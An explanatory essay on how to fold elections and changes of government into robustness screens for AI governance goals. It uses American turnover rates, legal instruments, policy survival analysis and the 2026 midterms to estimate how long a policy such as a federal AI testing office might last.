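# Methods for including changes of political power in robustness screens for AI governance goals

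## What a robustness screen does, and where a change of government enters it

AI governance is the work of deciding which laws, institutions and agreements should guide AI development, and getting governments and companies to adopt them. People in the field usually pursue intermediate goals rather than aiming directly at an end such as avoiding a catastrophe. An intermediate goal is a condition that someone can bring about within a few years and that makes a good outcome more likely later. Examples are secure data centres at the leading AI companies and a government office that tests new models before release. There are more goals than people to pursue them, and a goal that looks excellent if advanced AI arrives in 2030 may be nearly worthless if it arrives in 2045.

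A robustness screen is a way to choose among goals under this kind of uncertainty. The analyst writes down several possible futures, scores each goal in each one, and keeps the goals that do acceptably well in all or most. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to the risks of advanced AI, builds its futures from strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that matter to AI governance. One parameter is the time until transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did), and "five years" is a possible value. A scenario is a combination of such values, often with a story attached.

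The case for screening starts from the poor record of AI forecasting. Convergence Analysis cites a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely and changed their answers with the wording of the question, and a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI progress, by one analysis, only narrowly beat chance. Forecasting AI is hard partly because forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, and the arrival of transformative AI has no obvious precedent. Changes of government have many precedents. The United States has held a presidential election every four years since the eighteenth century, so the party in power is one of the few screen inputs with a long record, although analysts tend to hold it fixed.

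### Three goals, two futures and three decision rules

The simplest screen is a capability-focused matrix, whose scenarios differ only in facts about AI. In the example below, they differ only in when advanced AI arrives. The ratings are illustrative and use a scale of poor, fair, good, very good and excellent.

| Goal | Advanced AI in about 5 years | Advanced AI in about 20 years |
|---|---|---|
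| Protect AI companies' models against theft | Good: companies can start at once | Good: still needed, with regular upgrades |
| Set up a federal office that tests new models | Fair: the office is young and short of staff | Very good: it has time to hire and to build its tests |
| Agree a treaty that limits the most dangerous systems | Poor: the talks outlast the time available | Excellent: it binds every major developer |

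Existing research gives some support to the row on theft. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues judged policy objectives against nine high-level plans for getting safely through the arrival of powerful AI. They found better cybersecurity at AI developers desirable under almost all of the plans. Whether a larger American lead over China was desirable depended more on the plan, since some of the nine try to preserve a balance of power between states.

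The best goal depends on the decision rule. An analyst who wants the highest expected value multiplies each cell by the probability of its column and adds up the row. This requires probabilities and numerical scores rather than words like "good". Even without numerical scores, an analyst who is nearly certain of a late arrival would choose the treaty, and one who expects an early arrival would choose protection against theft. Between these cases, the choice depends on how much better "excellent" is than "good".

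The best-worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, needs no probabilities. The analyst finds the lowest rating in each row and chooses the goal whose lowest rating is highest. Protection against theft wins because it never falls below good, while the testing office falls to fair and the treaty to poor. The rule's drawback is that one bleak scenario can determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

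Another rule is to set a minimum rating and keep every goal that meets it in every column. A minimum of "fair" keeps theft protection and the testing office but removes the treaty, and raising it to "good" removes the testing office too. This rule is the closest of the three to what a screen does, since it produces a shortlist rather than a single winner. Robust decision making, a computer-assisted method, applies a similar idea to thousands of scenarios. Convergence Analysis asks that a robust plan meet its criteria across all plausible scenarios, but it lets the plan be conditional, with one strategy if the first scenario holds and a different one if the second does. Where no plan is clearly best, it leans towards interventions that support several plans, such as raising public awareness of AI risk.

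The table doesn't mention elections, but a twenty-year wait includes five presidential elections and a five-year wait includes one or two. The testing office is rated "very good" because it has time to hire and to build its tests, and that rating depends on the assumption that no president or Congress closes the office in the meantime. The arrival date therefore involves an unstated assumption about political turnover, which is a change in who holds the offices that can keep, alter or end a policy.

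### The axes of existing exercises

Published scenario work on AI mostly uses technical parameters. Convergence Analysis lists three commonly cited ones: the time until transformative AI, the speed of takeoff (how fast AI improves once it becomes very capable) and the difficulty of alignment (how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). As an example of combining parameters, it pairs each of three arrival dates from the economist Anton Korinek with each of three levels of alignment difficulty from the AI company Anthropic, which gives nine scenarios.

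On a grid like that, cooperation among states and companies looks strongest where AI arrives late and alignment is easy, and a worldwide moratorium looks strongest where alignment is very hard and time is short. Both depend on governments keeping their commitments for years, but the grid has no axis for whether they do.

Larger exercises add social parameters, and Convergence Analysis reviews two examples. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law includes the number of AI developers and whether they compete or cooperate, and its parameters give 486 possible combinations. Kilian and colleagues use 14 parameters with 47 values in total, enough for more than 15 million scenarios. Their parameters include race dynamics, international governance and corporate governance, but none covers a change of government.

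Convergence Analysis does not list elections among its parameters, but its approach leaves room for them. It holds that no single set of parameters is correct, and it allows parameters that describe the state of active policy agendas, such as whether international safety standards exist. Its research agenda *AI Clarity* also includes governance mechanisms among the things a scenario might vary. The group says that a parameter may be rigid for one actor and a lever for another. An election fits this description, since a charity that may not campaign has to take the result as given, while a party donor can try to change it.

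*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, came closer to including a change of government. Its five stories vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor controls development or many compete. Each story has two endings, and newly elected American presidents appear in at least two of the ten. One vows to stamp out AI-based crime and another calls a safety breakthrough an American victory, but neither reverses a predecessor's AI policy.

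CFG considered more than the two headline variables. It began with 25 candidate parameters and kept nine, treating each as a yes-or-no question. It then discarded implausible or irrelevant combinations of answers and grouped the rest into about ten stories. The 2024 US presidential election was one of the candidates, but CFG left it out as an "upstream" driver, reasoning that it mainly shapes "the broader playing field", for example through export controls and rivalry with China. Two of the nine parameters it kept, an escalating US–China contest and a multilateral safety agreement, depend partly on who governs.

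Leaving out upstream causes is a sensible way to avoid counting the same cause twice when describing how AI might develop, but it works less well for screening policy goals. An analyst can safely drop an upstream cause only if everything important that it affects passes through the remaining parameters, and none of CFG's nine parameters covers whether a domestic law, office or programme is still running. CFG worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and revised them to reflect, among other developments, Donald Trump's campaign for re-election. It chose not to assign likelihoods to the scenarios, so anyone who uses them unchanged can apply the best-worst-case and good-enough rules but must supply their own probabilities to calculate expected value.

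Screens leave parameters out partly to stay manageable. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly about roughly four to six parameters before they need other methods, and adding a parameter with two values doubles the number of columns. Hua and Belfield simplified the task by assessing each parameter separately. Convergence Analysis objects that this hides the effects of combinations, since a short wait for transformative AI might be welcome if alignment is easy and dreadful if it is hard. Changes of government and AI arrival dates also interact, because a longer wait gives a hostile government more chances to take office, and a separate note on political risk below the matrix would miss this.

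### Three ways a change of government alters a cell

Perry and Uuk (2019) raised this problem in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. They complained that researchers had written a good deal about which policies would reduce AI risk but very little about how governments make and carry out policies. They asked of a policy that does get through, "Would the next administration simply walk it back?", and also asked how an ideological swing between administrations would affect AI risk policies associated with the previous one. They left these questions for research and concluded only that a strategy has to be robust and also flexible enough to survive changing political conditions.

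Turnover can affect whether anyone achieves the goal in the first place. Perry and Uuk draw on a theory that policies pass during short "windows", when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. New administrations open and close these windows. Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, and the window closed when his administration failed to pass the bill. Turnover can also help a goal, since the next government may readily create a testing office that the present one refuses to create.

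A goal also has to last until it is needed. Suppose Congress creates the testing office in 2027 and the first system that badly needs testing appears in 2035. The office must still exist then, after two presidential elections, and its record before that matters much less. Some goals are more likely to last than others, and a capability-focused matrix does not capture this difference. A company that has already rebuilt its data centres to prevent theft has its own reasons to keep the security measures, even if a new government drops the rule that prompted them. An office that depends on federal money has no similar protection against a change of government.

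Officials then have to carry the policy out. Perry and Uuk say this takes both capacity (staff, training, money) and will, and note that capacity is easier to influence from outside. A new administration can change both without changing the law. For example, an office could keep its legal basis but have no director, lose half its testers and be told to avoid upsetting the industry. A check of the statutes alone would not show that it was failing at its job.

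If a goal has an even chance of adoption, an even chance of lasting once adopted, and an even chance of proper execution if it lasts, it delivers one time in eight. A matrix that rates only the benefit of a working policy would then overstate the goal's value eightfold. If every cell shrank by the same proportion, the expected-value and best-worst-case rules would still rank the goals in the same order, though a goal near the passing threshold could fall below it. A change of government alters the ranking when it reduces the value of some goals proportionally more than others, and much of that difference comes from the legal form of the policy.

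### American instruments and who can undo them

An instrument is the legal form of a policy. The same goal can often be pursued through several instruments. For example, a testing office could be based on a president's order, an act of Congress, or little more than the cooperation of the companies it tests.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A written instruction from the president to federal agencies, based on powers that the Constitution or an existing law gives the president | Any later president, with a new order; Congress, by law; the courts |
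| Agency regulation | A binding rule that a federal agency issues under powers from Congress, usually after public comment | The agency, usually through the same procedure; Congress, by law; the courts |
| Statute | A law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto | Congress, with another statute; the courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| Appropriation | A law that lets an agency spend money, usually for one year at a time | Congress, by cutting the money or by not renewing it |
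| Voluntary agreement | A promise by companies, to the government or to one another, with no legal penalty behind it | Any party that walks away |
| State law | A law that a state's legislature passes, normally with the governor's signature | The state's legislature; Congress, with a federal law that overrides it; the courts |

An executive order is the only form of binding federal policy here that a new president can end alone and in a day, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Ending a regulation takes longer, because the agency must normally give reasons that will stand up in court. To repeal most statutes, opponents need 60 of the 100 senators to bring the repeal to a vote, and then the president's signature. The same hurdles make a statute hard to pass, so a screen that counts durability but not the difficulty of adoption would favour laws that cannot pass Congress.

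When Congress is deadlocked, permanent statutes stay in force but yearly appropriations run out, so an office created by statute can lose its budget and still exist in law. No president can repeal a state law, but a newly elected state government might, and Congress might override it.

Most of the evidence on how long policies survive is American and may not apply in other countries. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a statute without the opposition's support, so statutes probably outlast executive decisions by less there than in the United States.

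## How often power changes party

The legal form of a policy matters most when someone who wants to end it gains the power to do so. A screen therefore needs an estimate of how often that happens. "Change of power" covers several events that threaten different policies. A president can lose to a rival party, or retire and hand over to an ally. A party can also lose the legislature but keep the presidency.

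Marx, Pons and Rollet (2024) distinguish some of these events in *Electoral Turnovers*. They compiled the results of 3,985 national elections between 1946 and 2018 to study how countries fare after voters reject an incumbent. They define an electoral turnover as an election in which the incumbent candidate or party fails to come first, measured by votes in presidential elections and seats in parliamentary ones. An executive turnover happens when an election produces a new leader from a different party, unless the old ruling party stood aside and backed the new one. Executive turnover is close to partisan alternation, in which control passes from one party to another. The table applies these distinctions to five cases.

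| Event | Did the incumbent side lose the vote? | New leader? | New party leading the executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French presidential election, 2007 | No | Yes | No |
| Danish parliamentary election, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes |
| British change of prime minister, 2016 | No election | Yes | No |
| US midterm elections, 2026 | Yes, in both chambers | No | No |

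In Denmark the governing party, Venstre, again won the most seats, with 26.3% against 24.6% for the Social Democrats, but the Social Democrats' leader had more allies in parliament and became prime minister.

The British case shows that counting only changes of party can miss important changes of leader. A Labour government created the Department of Energy and Climate Change in 2008. The department survived the change of party in 2010, but Theresa May abolished it within days of taking over from David Cameron, a fellow Conservative.

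### The worldwide rate

To measure how often incumbents lose, Marx and colleagues defined the incumbent in presidential elections as the leader or party that had held executive power for at least 365 days of the previous two years, which allows for caretaker governments. The sitting leader ran in person in 56.3% of these presidential elections. For parliamentary elections, they defined the incumbent as the party that had won the most seats in the previous election. They excluded elections with no identifiable incumbent, no opponent or no real consequence, among others, which left a main sample of 2,488 elections, 671 presidential and 1,817 parliamentary.

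In the working-paper version of *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2022) used a sample of almost the same size and found that incumbent defeats were rarest in the 1960s and have become more common since the early 1990s. Incumbents now lose around 40% of elections.

That worldwide rate is a poor input for a screen about a particular country. About 41% of the elections took place under autocracies, where ruling parties can often prevent their own defeat, so the rate in democracies is probably higher. The rate also includes many elections that don't choose the executive. Only slightly more than half of the parliamentary elections choose a head of state or government; elections for the US House of Representatives, for example, do not. An analyst studying one country should count that country's elections and use the worldwide rate mainly as a check when the national record is very short.

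The worldwide data are more useful for judging whether new governments behave differently. Marx and colleagues compared elections that incumbents narrowly lost with ones they narrowly won, a method called regression discontinuity. Chance plays a large part in very close results, so later differences probably come from the result itself. A challenger's victory increased how much government intervention in the economy changed by 0.21 standard deviations. In the 2022 version of the paper, it had almost no effect on the level of intervention. New governments therefore seem to change policy more than re-elected ones, but in no consistent direction, so an analyst has to consider what the particular challengers want.

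### American presidents since 1948

The United States held 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, and the White House changed party in 11 of them (55%): 1952, 1960, 1968, 1976, 1980, 1992, 2000, 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. This estimate is rough because there were so few elections. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small samples, is 34% to 74%.

The average combines elections in which the sitting president runs with those in which he does not, and the two groups differ greatly. The table gives the share of elections in each group that changed the party in the White House, with an earlier period for comparison. It starts in 1872 because the 1868 election is hard to classify. The president at the time, Andrew Johnson, was a Democrat who had been elected vice president on a Republican-led ticket.

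| Period | Sitting president ran | Sitting president did not run | All elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1872–1944 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| 1948–2024 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Sitting presidents lost a third of the time in both periods. The political scientist David Mayhew got a similar result for elections from 1788 to 2004. He found that parties kept the presidency about two-thirds of the time when they ran the incumbent and half the time when they ran someone else.

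The record on open elections is much less consistent. The rate of party change is 43% in the earlier period, 50% in Mayhew's count and 88% since 1948, but the last figure comes from only eight elections. The next presidential election, in 2028, will be open because the Constitution bars Donald Trump from winning a third term. The historical record alone could support any probability of party change from about 50% to nearly 90%, so an analyst should run the screen at both ends of that range.

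### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A screen usually looks more than one election ahead. Suppose there are two parties, and each election changes the party in power with probability *q*, independently of other elections. An analyst might then want to know how likely a policy's opponents are to hold office on some future date, or how likely they are to have held office at least once by then.

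For the chance that opponents hold office on a given date, call the probability after *n* elections *p*ₙ. Opponents can be in power after the latest election because they already held office and kept it, or because the policy's own party held office and lost it. Adding the two gives

*p*ₙ = *p*ₙ₋₁(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*ₙ₋₁)*q*.

The policy's own party starts in power, so *p*₀ = 0. Applying the rule repeatedly from there gives

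*p*ₙ = (1 − (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ) / 2.

A hostile turnover gives power to a party other than the one that made the policy. None occurs only if the policy's party wins all *n* elections, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hostile turnover is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The results for *q* = 55% are as follows.

| Presidential elections | Opponents hold office afterwards | Opponents have held office at least once |
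|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 98% |

Suppose power has a 55% chance of changing party at each election. After two elections, the chance that a policy's opponents have held office at some point is about 30 percentage points higher than the chance that they are in office after the second. The difference is the chance that opponents win the first election and lose the second (0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30), which returns the policy's allies to office.

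Whether this return helps depends on how easily the policy can be restored. Each Democratic president since 1993 has rescinded the American rule that denies aid money to foreign groups that provide or promote abortion, and each Republican president has restored it. For a policy like that, the analyst needs the chance that opponents hold office on the relevant date. The federal testing office in the earlier example would be harder to restore. If a hostile president closed it in 2029, its staff would find other jobs and its test equipment would age, and a friendly president in 2033 would have to persuade Congress to pay for a new one. For a policy that does not return once repealed, the analyst needs the chance that a hostile government has held office at least once by the relevant date.

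The same arithmetic applies to the two arrival dates in the earlier matrix. A five-year wait includes one or two presidential elections, so the chance of at least one hostile president is 55% or 80%. A twenty-year wait includes five elections, which raises the chance to 98%. These are not the chances that the policy ends, since hostile governments leave many inherited policies alone.

### Where the simple formulas go wrong

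American presidential elections have not behaved like independent draws. For the 19 pairs of consecutive elections from 1948 to 2024, the formulas predict at least one change of party in 80% of pairs and the rival party in office at the end of 50%. At least one change actually occurred in 18 pairs (95%), and the rival party held office at the end of 15 (79%). The only pair without a change is 1984 and 1988, both Republican victories. The pairs overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 19 separate cases, but the pattern is clear. A party that takes the White House from its rival usually keeps it for a second term and then loses it. Only 3 of the 10 changes before 2024 were followed by another change at the next election, compared with 8 of the 9 elections that kept the same party in power.

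A better calculation uses one rate for elections in which the sitting president runs and another for open elections. If a policy dates from a president's first year and he runs again, his party keeps the presidency through the next two elections only if he wins re-election (two-thirds) and his party then wins the open election (one-eighth, on the record since 1948). The chance of at least one hostile turnover is therefore about 92%, or 67% with Mayhew's 50% for open elections. The simple formula's 80% lies between these figures, but it overstates the early risk to a first-term president's policy, because it puts the risk at the first election at 55% when the record of sitting presidents suggests 33%. That lower risk does not apply to a second-term president's policy, because the next election is open.

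It is harder to establish whether one election result causes the next. The regression-discontinuity comparison by Marx and colleagues gives some reason to think it does. In the four years after a challenger's narrow victory, a combined measure of economic performance improved by 0.27 standard deviations relative to narrow victories by incumbents. The winner's approval ratings also improved after a few years in office. Both improvements should help a new government win again. But Marx and colleagues found little evidence that leaders who had narrowly taken power did better at later elections than those who had narrowly kept it. The American pattern may be due more to the two-term limit, which forces a successful president off the ballot after eight years.

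The rate at which power changes party varies over time. In the United States, it rose from 37% of presidential elections in 1872–1944 to 55% since 1948. The last three elections all changed the party in power, which had not happened since the 1880s and 1890s. An estimate based on a long record uses more data but mixes periods that may have little in common, while one based only on recent elections may reflect a temporary run of close contests.

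Only one of the formulas depends on the assumption of two parties. The first hostile turnover happens when the policy's party loses power, whoever replaces it, so that calculation works for any number of parties. The chance that opponents hold office on a given date rises with more parties, because a party that has lost power must beat more rivals to return. With three equally strong parties, that chance would settle at about two-thirds instead of half.

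Coalition governments make changes of power harder to count. In parliamentary elections that choose a leader, a challenger's narrow win over the incumbent party raises the chance of an executive turnover by only 38 percentage points, according to Marx and colleagues, partly because the losing party can sometimes build a new coalition and stay in power. In the codebook to their *National Elections Database*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025) treat Germany's conservative CDU and CSU as one party because they form their alliance before the vote, but count the Social Democrats (SPD) separately, even when the SPD later joins the conservatives in a "grand coalition".

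This is a reasonable way to record elections, but it can mislead an analyst who wants to know whether a policy is in danger. The German chancellorship passed from one of these sides to the other in 2005, 2021 and 2025, but between 1998 and 2025 the SPD was out of the cabinet only from 2009 to 2013. When a conservative became chancellor in 2005, the SPD stayed in the cabinet and could resist the repeal of a policy it had introduced in 2004. In such a system, the analyst should count the elections after which every party willing to defend the policy has left the government.

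### Congress changes on its own schedule

Statutes and federal budgets also depend on Congress. Voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years, including at the midterm elections halfway through a presidential term. The table shows how often a midterm changed the majority party in each chamber.

| Midterm elections | House changed party | Senate changed party |
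|---|---|---|
| 1950–1990 | 1 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| 1994–2026 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| All | 7 of 20 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

The House and Senate totals are both seven, but neither is much use for a forecast today. House control changed at only one midterm in the 40 years to 1990, then at six of the next nine. All seven House changes and six of the seven Senate changes went against the president's party. The exception was 2002, when the Republicans under George W. Bush won back the Senate majority they had lost the year before, when one of their senators left the party.

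The November 2026 midterms moved both chambers of Congress from Republican to Democratic control, while the president stayed in office. Republicans held a 53–47 Senate majority before the election, according to Scripps News's *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), and Democrats won 56 seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. In the House, a recount in Minnesota brought Democrats to 260 seats against 173 for Republicans, as Anna Commander reported in Newsweek's *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (2026). Two Louisiana seats remained open as of 4 December, with run-offs due on 12 December. Before the Minnesota result, The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) put the Democrats' gain at 45 House seats, compared with 40 in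 the 2018 midterms.

Even a victory this large gives the Democrats limited power to change the law. If every Democratic senator agrees, they still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). NPR adds that the parties will have to agree on the 12 annual spending bills, and that the president's cabinet nominees will need some Democratic votes.

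The effect on a policy therefore depends on its legal instrument and on who opposes it. An executive order by Trump remains his to keep or withdraw. A programme he favours that Congress funds each year now needs the approval of a hostile majority. A statute he wants to repeal is now safer, because he has lost the majorities that might have helped him repeal it. A single entry for "change of government in 2026" could not represent these opposite effects, so a screen needs to record who holds each office that can end the policy.

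Multiplying separate probabilities for the president, House and Senate would also be a mistake, because control of the three tends to change together. Since 1948, 9 of the 11 presidents who took the White House from the other party began with majorities in both chambers, counting the evenly split Senates of 2001 and 2021, where the vice president had the deciding vote. Six of the nine lost at least one chamber at their first midterm. Opponents of a statute are therefore most likely to control all three in the two years after they win the presidency, though the Senate's 60-vote threshold may still stop them.

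### When to use polls and prediction markets instead

Base rates are most useful for elections so distant that nobody knows the candidates or the state of the economy. Polls carry little information that early, but they become much more informative in the last months before a vote, when an analyst should give a good polling average far more weight than a base rate from 20 past elections. Prediction markets, where people bet on results, offer a probability earlier than polls do. Their prices are less reliable for elections several years away, because few people trade and those who do must tie up their money for a long time.

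A large midterm victory has been a poor predictor of the next presidential election. The House changed party at six midterms between 1954 and 2022, and the party that gained it won the presidency two years later three times. The Republicans took both chambers in 1994 but lost the 1996 presidential election, while the Democrats took both in 2006 and won the presidency in 2008. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence about 2028, and the absence of a sitting president from the ballot probably deserves more weight.

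For a policy that must survive several elections, an analyst can use a market price or polling average for the next election and historical rates for the rest. Before doing so, it helps to check whether the extra precision would affect the choice of goal. At the ends of the 34%–74% interval, the chance of at least one hostile turnover over two elections is 56% and 93%, respectively. If the same goal ranks first in the screen at both values, a better election forecast won't change the result.

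## What the half-life of a policy measures

A hostile government can end a policy but often leaves it alone, and policies also end under friendly governments. An analyst filling in a screen therefore needs to estimate the chance that a policy adopted now will still be working when advanced AI arrives. A common summary is the half-life, the time by which half of a group of similar policies has ended. The term comes from the physics of radioactive decay and fits policies less well, because a policy's chance of ending can change with its age and with who holds power, while a radioactive atom's chance of decaying stays constant.

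### Survival curves and hazards

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, such as how long patients live after a treatment. For policies, the survival curve shows the share still in force at each age, and the hazard is the probability that a policy still in force ends during the next period. If 10 of 100 policies end in their first year, the hazard for that year is 10%. If 9 of the remaining 90 end in the second year, the hazard is still 10%, and the survival curve has fallen to 81%.

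A constant hazard gives a simple formula for the half-life. Let *h* be the hazard per year, and divide each year into very short periods of length *d*. A policy survives each period with probability 1 − *hd*, and *T* years contain *T*/*d* periods. As the periods get shorter, the chance of surviving all of them approaches exp(−*hT*). Half the policies have ended when

exp(−*hT*) = 1/2, so *T* = ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.69 / *h*.

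A hazard of 4% a year gives a half-life of about 17 years, and 2% gives about 35.

Most studies finish while some of the policies are still in force. Statisticians call these cases right-censored, because the researcher knows how long the policy has lasted so far but not when it will end. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) tracked 426 American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended and 175 were still running. Leaving out the survivors would remove many of the most durable agencies from the estimate.

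If the hazard is constant, the standard solution is to divide the number of endings by the total years the agencies were at risk. For Lewis's 6,550 agency-years of data, this gives a hazard of 3.8% a year and a half-life of about 18 years. If he had counted the 175 survivors as ending in 1997, the hazard would have been 6.5% and the half-life less than 11 years.

### When a single half-life misleads

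The hazard of a real policy changes with age. In 1967, the economist Anthony Downs claimed that the longer a government agency has existed, the less likely it is to be closed. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) tested this claim in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, using a slightly smaller version of the same data. They found that the hazard starts low, peaks about five years after an agency's creation and then falls, and their tests rejected a constant hazard. They argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is failing or defying them, and that they hesitate because closing an agency is costly and almost impossible to reverse. The estimates for older agencies are less certain because few agencies in the data lasted 30 years.

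An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a type of policy has a hazard of 10% a year for five years and 1% after that. A researcher who studied only the first five years would calculate a half-life of 7 years and expect 14% of the policies to reach age 20. In fact 52% would reach it, and the half-life would be 24 years.

The average hazard of a group of policies can fall over time even if no individual policy becomes safer with age. If half of the policies have a constant hazard of 20% a year and the other half 1%, the average falls from 10.5% to about 3.5% in ten years because most of the fragile policies have ended. An analyst who expects a new AI office to become secure after a decade should therefore ask whether it resembles the agencies that survived.

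Elections cause a different problem because they concentrate risk on particular dates. An executive order that a president signs a month before handing over to a rival faces most of its risk of being revoked almost at once. The same order from a president who has just taken office may be safe for four years. A half-life averaged over both orders would be wrong for each.

### A formula with a separate risk for hostile turnovers

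A better model for a screen separates the ordinary risk from the risk at a change of power:

survival to year *T* = exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*)ᵏ

Here *h* is the ordinary yearly hazard, which covers causes such as budget cuts, scandals and court rulings, *r* is the chance that a hostile turnover leads to repeal, and *k* is the number of hostile turnovers before year *T*. A second term for the same hostile party does not add to *k*. With two parties, *k* can reach 2 only if the policy's own party returns to power and loses it again, which takes at least three elections.

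In this example, which uses invented numbers, the federal testing office described earlier opens in January 2027 and must still be working in January 2035. The ordinary hazard is 2% a year, so the office has an 85% chance of surviving the eight years if there is no hostile turnover. If *r* is 30%, one hostile turnover reduces that chance to 60%.

The analyst does not know which case will apply. With the earlier 55% chance of a party change at each election, the chance of at least one hostile turnover over two elections is 80%. Weighting the two survival figures by 80% and 20% gives an overall figure of 65%.

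A constant hazard of 5.4% would also give 65% survival in 2035, but its estimates for earlier years would be wrong. It puts survival in January 2029 at 90%, whereas the two-part formula gives 96% just before that month's inauguration and about 80% once the new president, who may be hostile to the policy, has had the chance to act. The difference matters if advanced AI might arrive in 2029.

The office's chance of surviving to 2035 depends heavily on *r*. With the same ordinary hazard and elections, it is 82% if *r* is 5% and 24% if *r* is 90%. Time spent improving the estimate of *r* is therefore likely to be more useful than time spent on *h*.

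Lewis provides a rough check on *r* for agencies. He found that an agency's hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. If the ordinary hazard is 2%, four years of that extra risk are equivalent to an *r* of about 5%. When control of both the presidency and Congress switched from one party to the other, the hazard rose by 236%, equivalent to an *r* of about 17%. Both figures are well below the invented 30%, but they average over many agencies that no party much wanted to close, so a contested AI office could face a higher risk.

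The formula simplifies in three ways. It places the political risk at the moment of turnover, while Lewis's estimates spread it over the years that opponents hold office. It uses the same *r* at every turnover, although a policy that has survived one hostile government is probably more likely to survive another. And it gives the chance of unbroken survival, so it understates the prospects of a policy that friendly governments routinely restore.

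### What counts as the end of a policy

All these calculations require a decision about when a policy has ended. A policy survives formally if its legal text remains in force and functionally if it still has its intended effect, and either can happen without the other.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on science and technology from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so the office still exists in law, though it has had no staff for three decades. Lewis sensibly counts it as ending in 1995.

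Reorganisations are harder to classify. The National Biological Service, a wildlife research agency, also lost its independence around that time, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis's definition counts an agency as dead if its name, location and functions all change, even if its personnel and some of its work continue. An analyst interested in wildlife research might say the policy survived. A renamed agency can also keep its staff but receive a different mission. This possibility matters for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025.

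An order can also end after it has achieved its purpose. Suppose a president orders the Department of Energy to build a secure facility for testing AI models, and the next president revokes the order a month after the facility opens. The facility remains, and the people using it might notice no difference, but a database of revoked orders would record the order as a failure.

The half-life can differ several-fold depending on how an ending is defined. In *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues compare Lewis's work with an earlier study by Herbert Kaufman, who found that only 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. With a constant hazard, Kaufman's figure implies a half-life of about 210 years, roughly twelve times the 18 years that Lewis's data imply. Kuipers and colleagues attribute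 part of the gap to definitions. Kaufman recorded a death only when the boundary around a group of staff disappeared, while Lewis counted a combined change of name and function as a death. The samples also differ, since Kaufman's agencies had already survived until 1923 and all belonged to executive departments.

A policy's measured half-life depends on how survival is defined. Suppose legislatures create 100 testing offices. Ten years later, they have repealed the laws behind 10 of them, and another 30 exist in law but have too little money or staff to test anything. Formal survival is 90% and functional survival is 60%. At a constant hazard, these rates imply half-lives of 66 years and 14 years, respectively.

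Most screens need functional survival, but researchers find formal survival easier to measure. Carpenter and Lewis studied only formal endings, so they counted an agency as surviving even if budget cuts had made it "effectively dead", partly because they considered such cases rare. That assumption is less safe for an AI testing office, which could stop functioning if a few dozen specialists left. The analyst should write down the required work in advance, such as testing every major model before release, and count the policy as alive only while that work continues.

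### Lifespan and counterfactual persistence

A long-lasting policy may make little difference if someone else would have adopted it soon anyway. Counterfactual persistence measures how much adopting a policy now raises the chance that it is in force at a later date. In the testing office example, suppose the chance of a working office in 2035 is 65% if Congress creates one in 2027 and 40% if Congress rejects it that year, since a later Congress might create one. The counterfactual persistence of the 2027 decision is then 25 percentage points.

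The best evidence on this quantity comes from a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted its abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 US state policies that went to close referendums after 1900. Passing the referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because those that passed were generally more popular and more likely to become law eventually anyway. Freitas-Groff used regression discontinuity, the method also used in the research on narrow election results. He limited the data to votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. He then estimated how a policy's chance of being in force decades later varied with its vote share, and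 measured the jump at the threshold, which should reflect the effect of passing.

On referendum day, the gap between policies that barely passed and those that barely failed is 100 percentage points by definition. A century later, just under 80% of the first group and just under 40% of the second were in place. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from failed policies that later became law, and about a third from the loss of policies that had passed. For these policies, the chance that they would have become law anyway mattered more than the risk of repeal.

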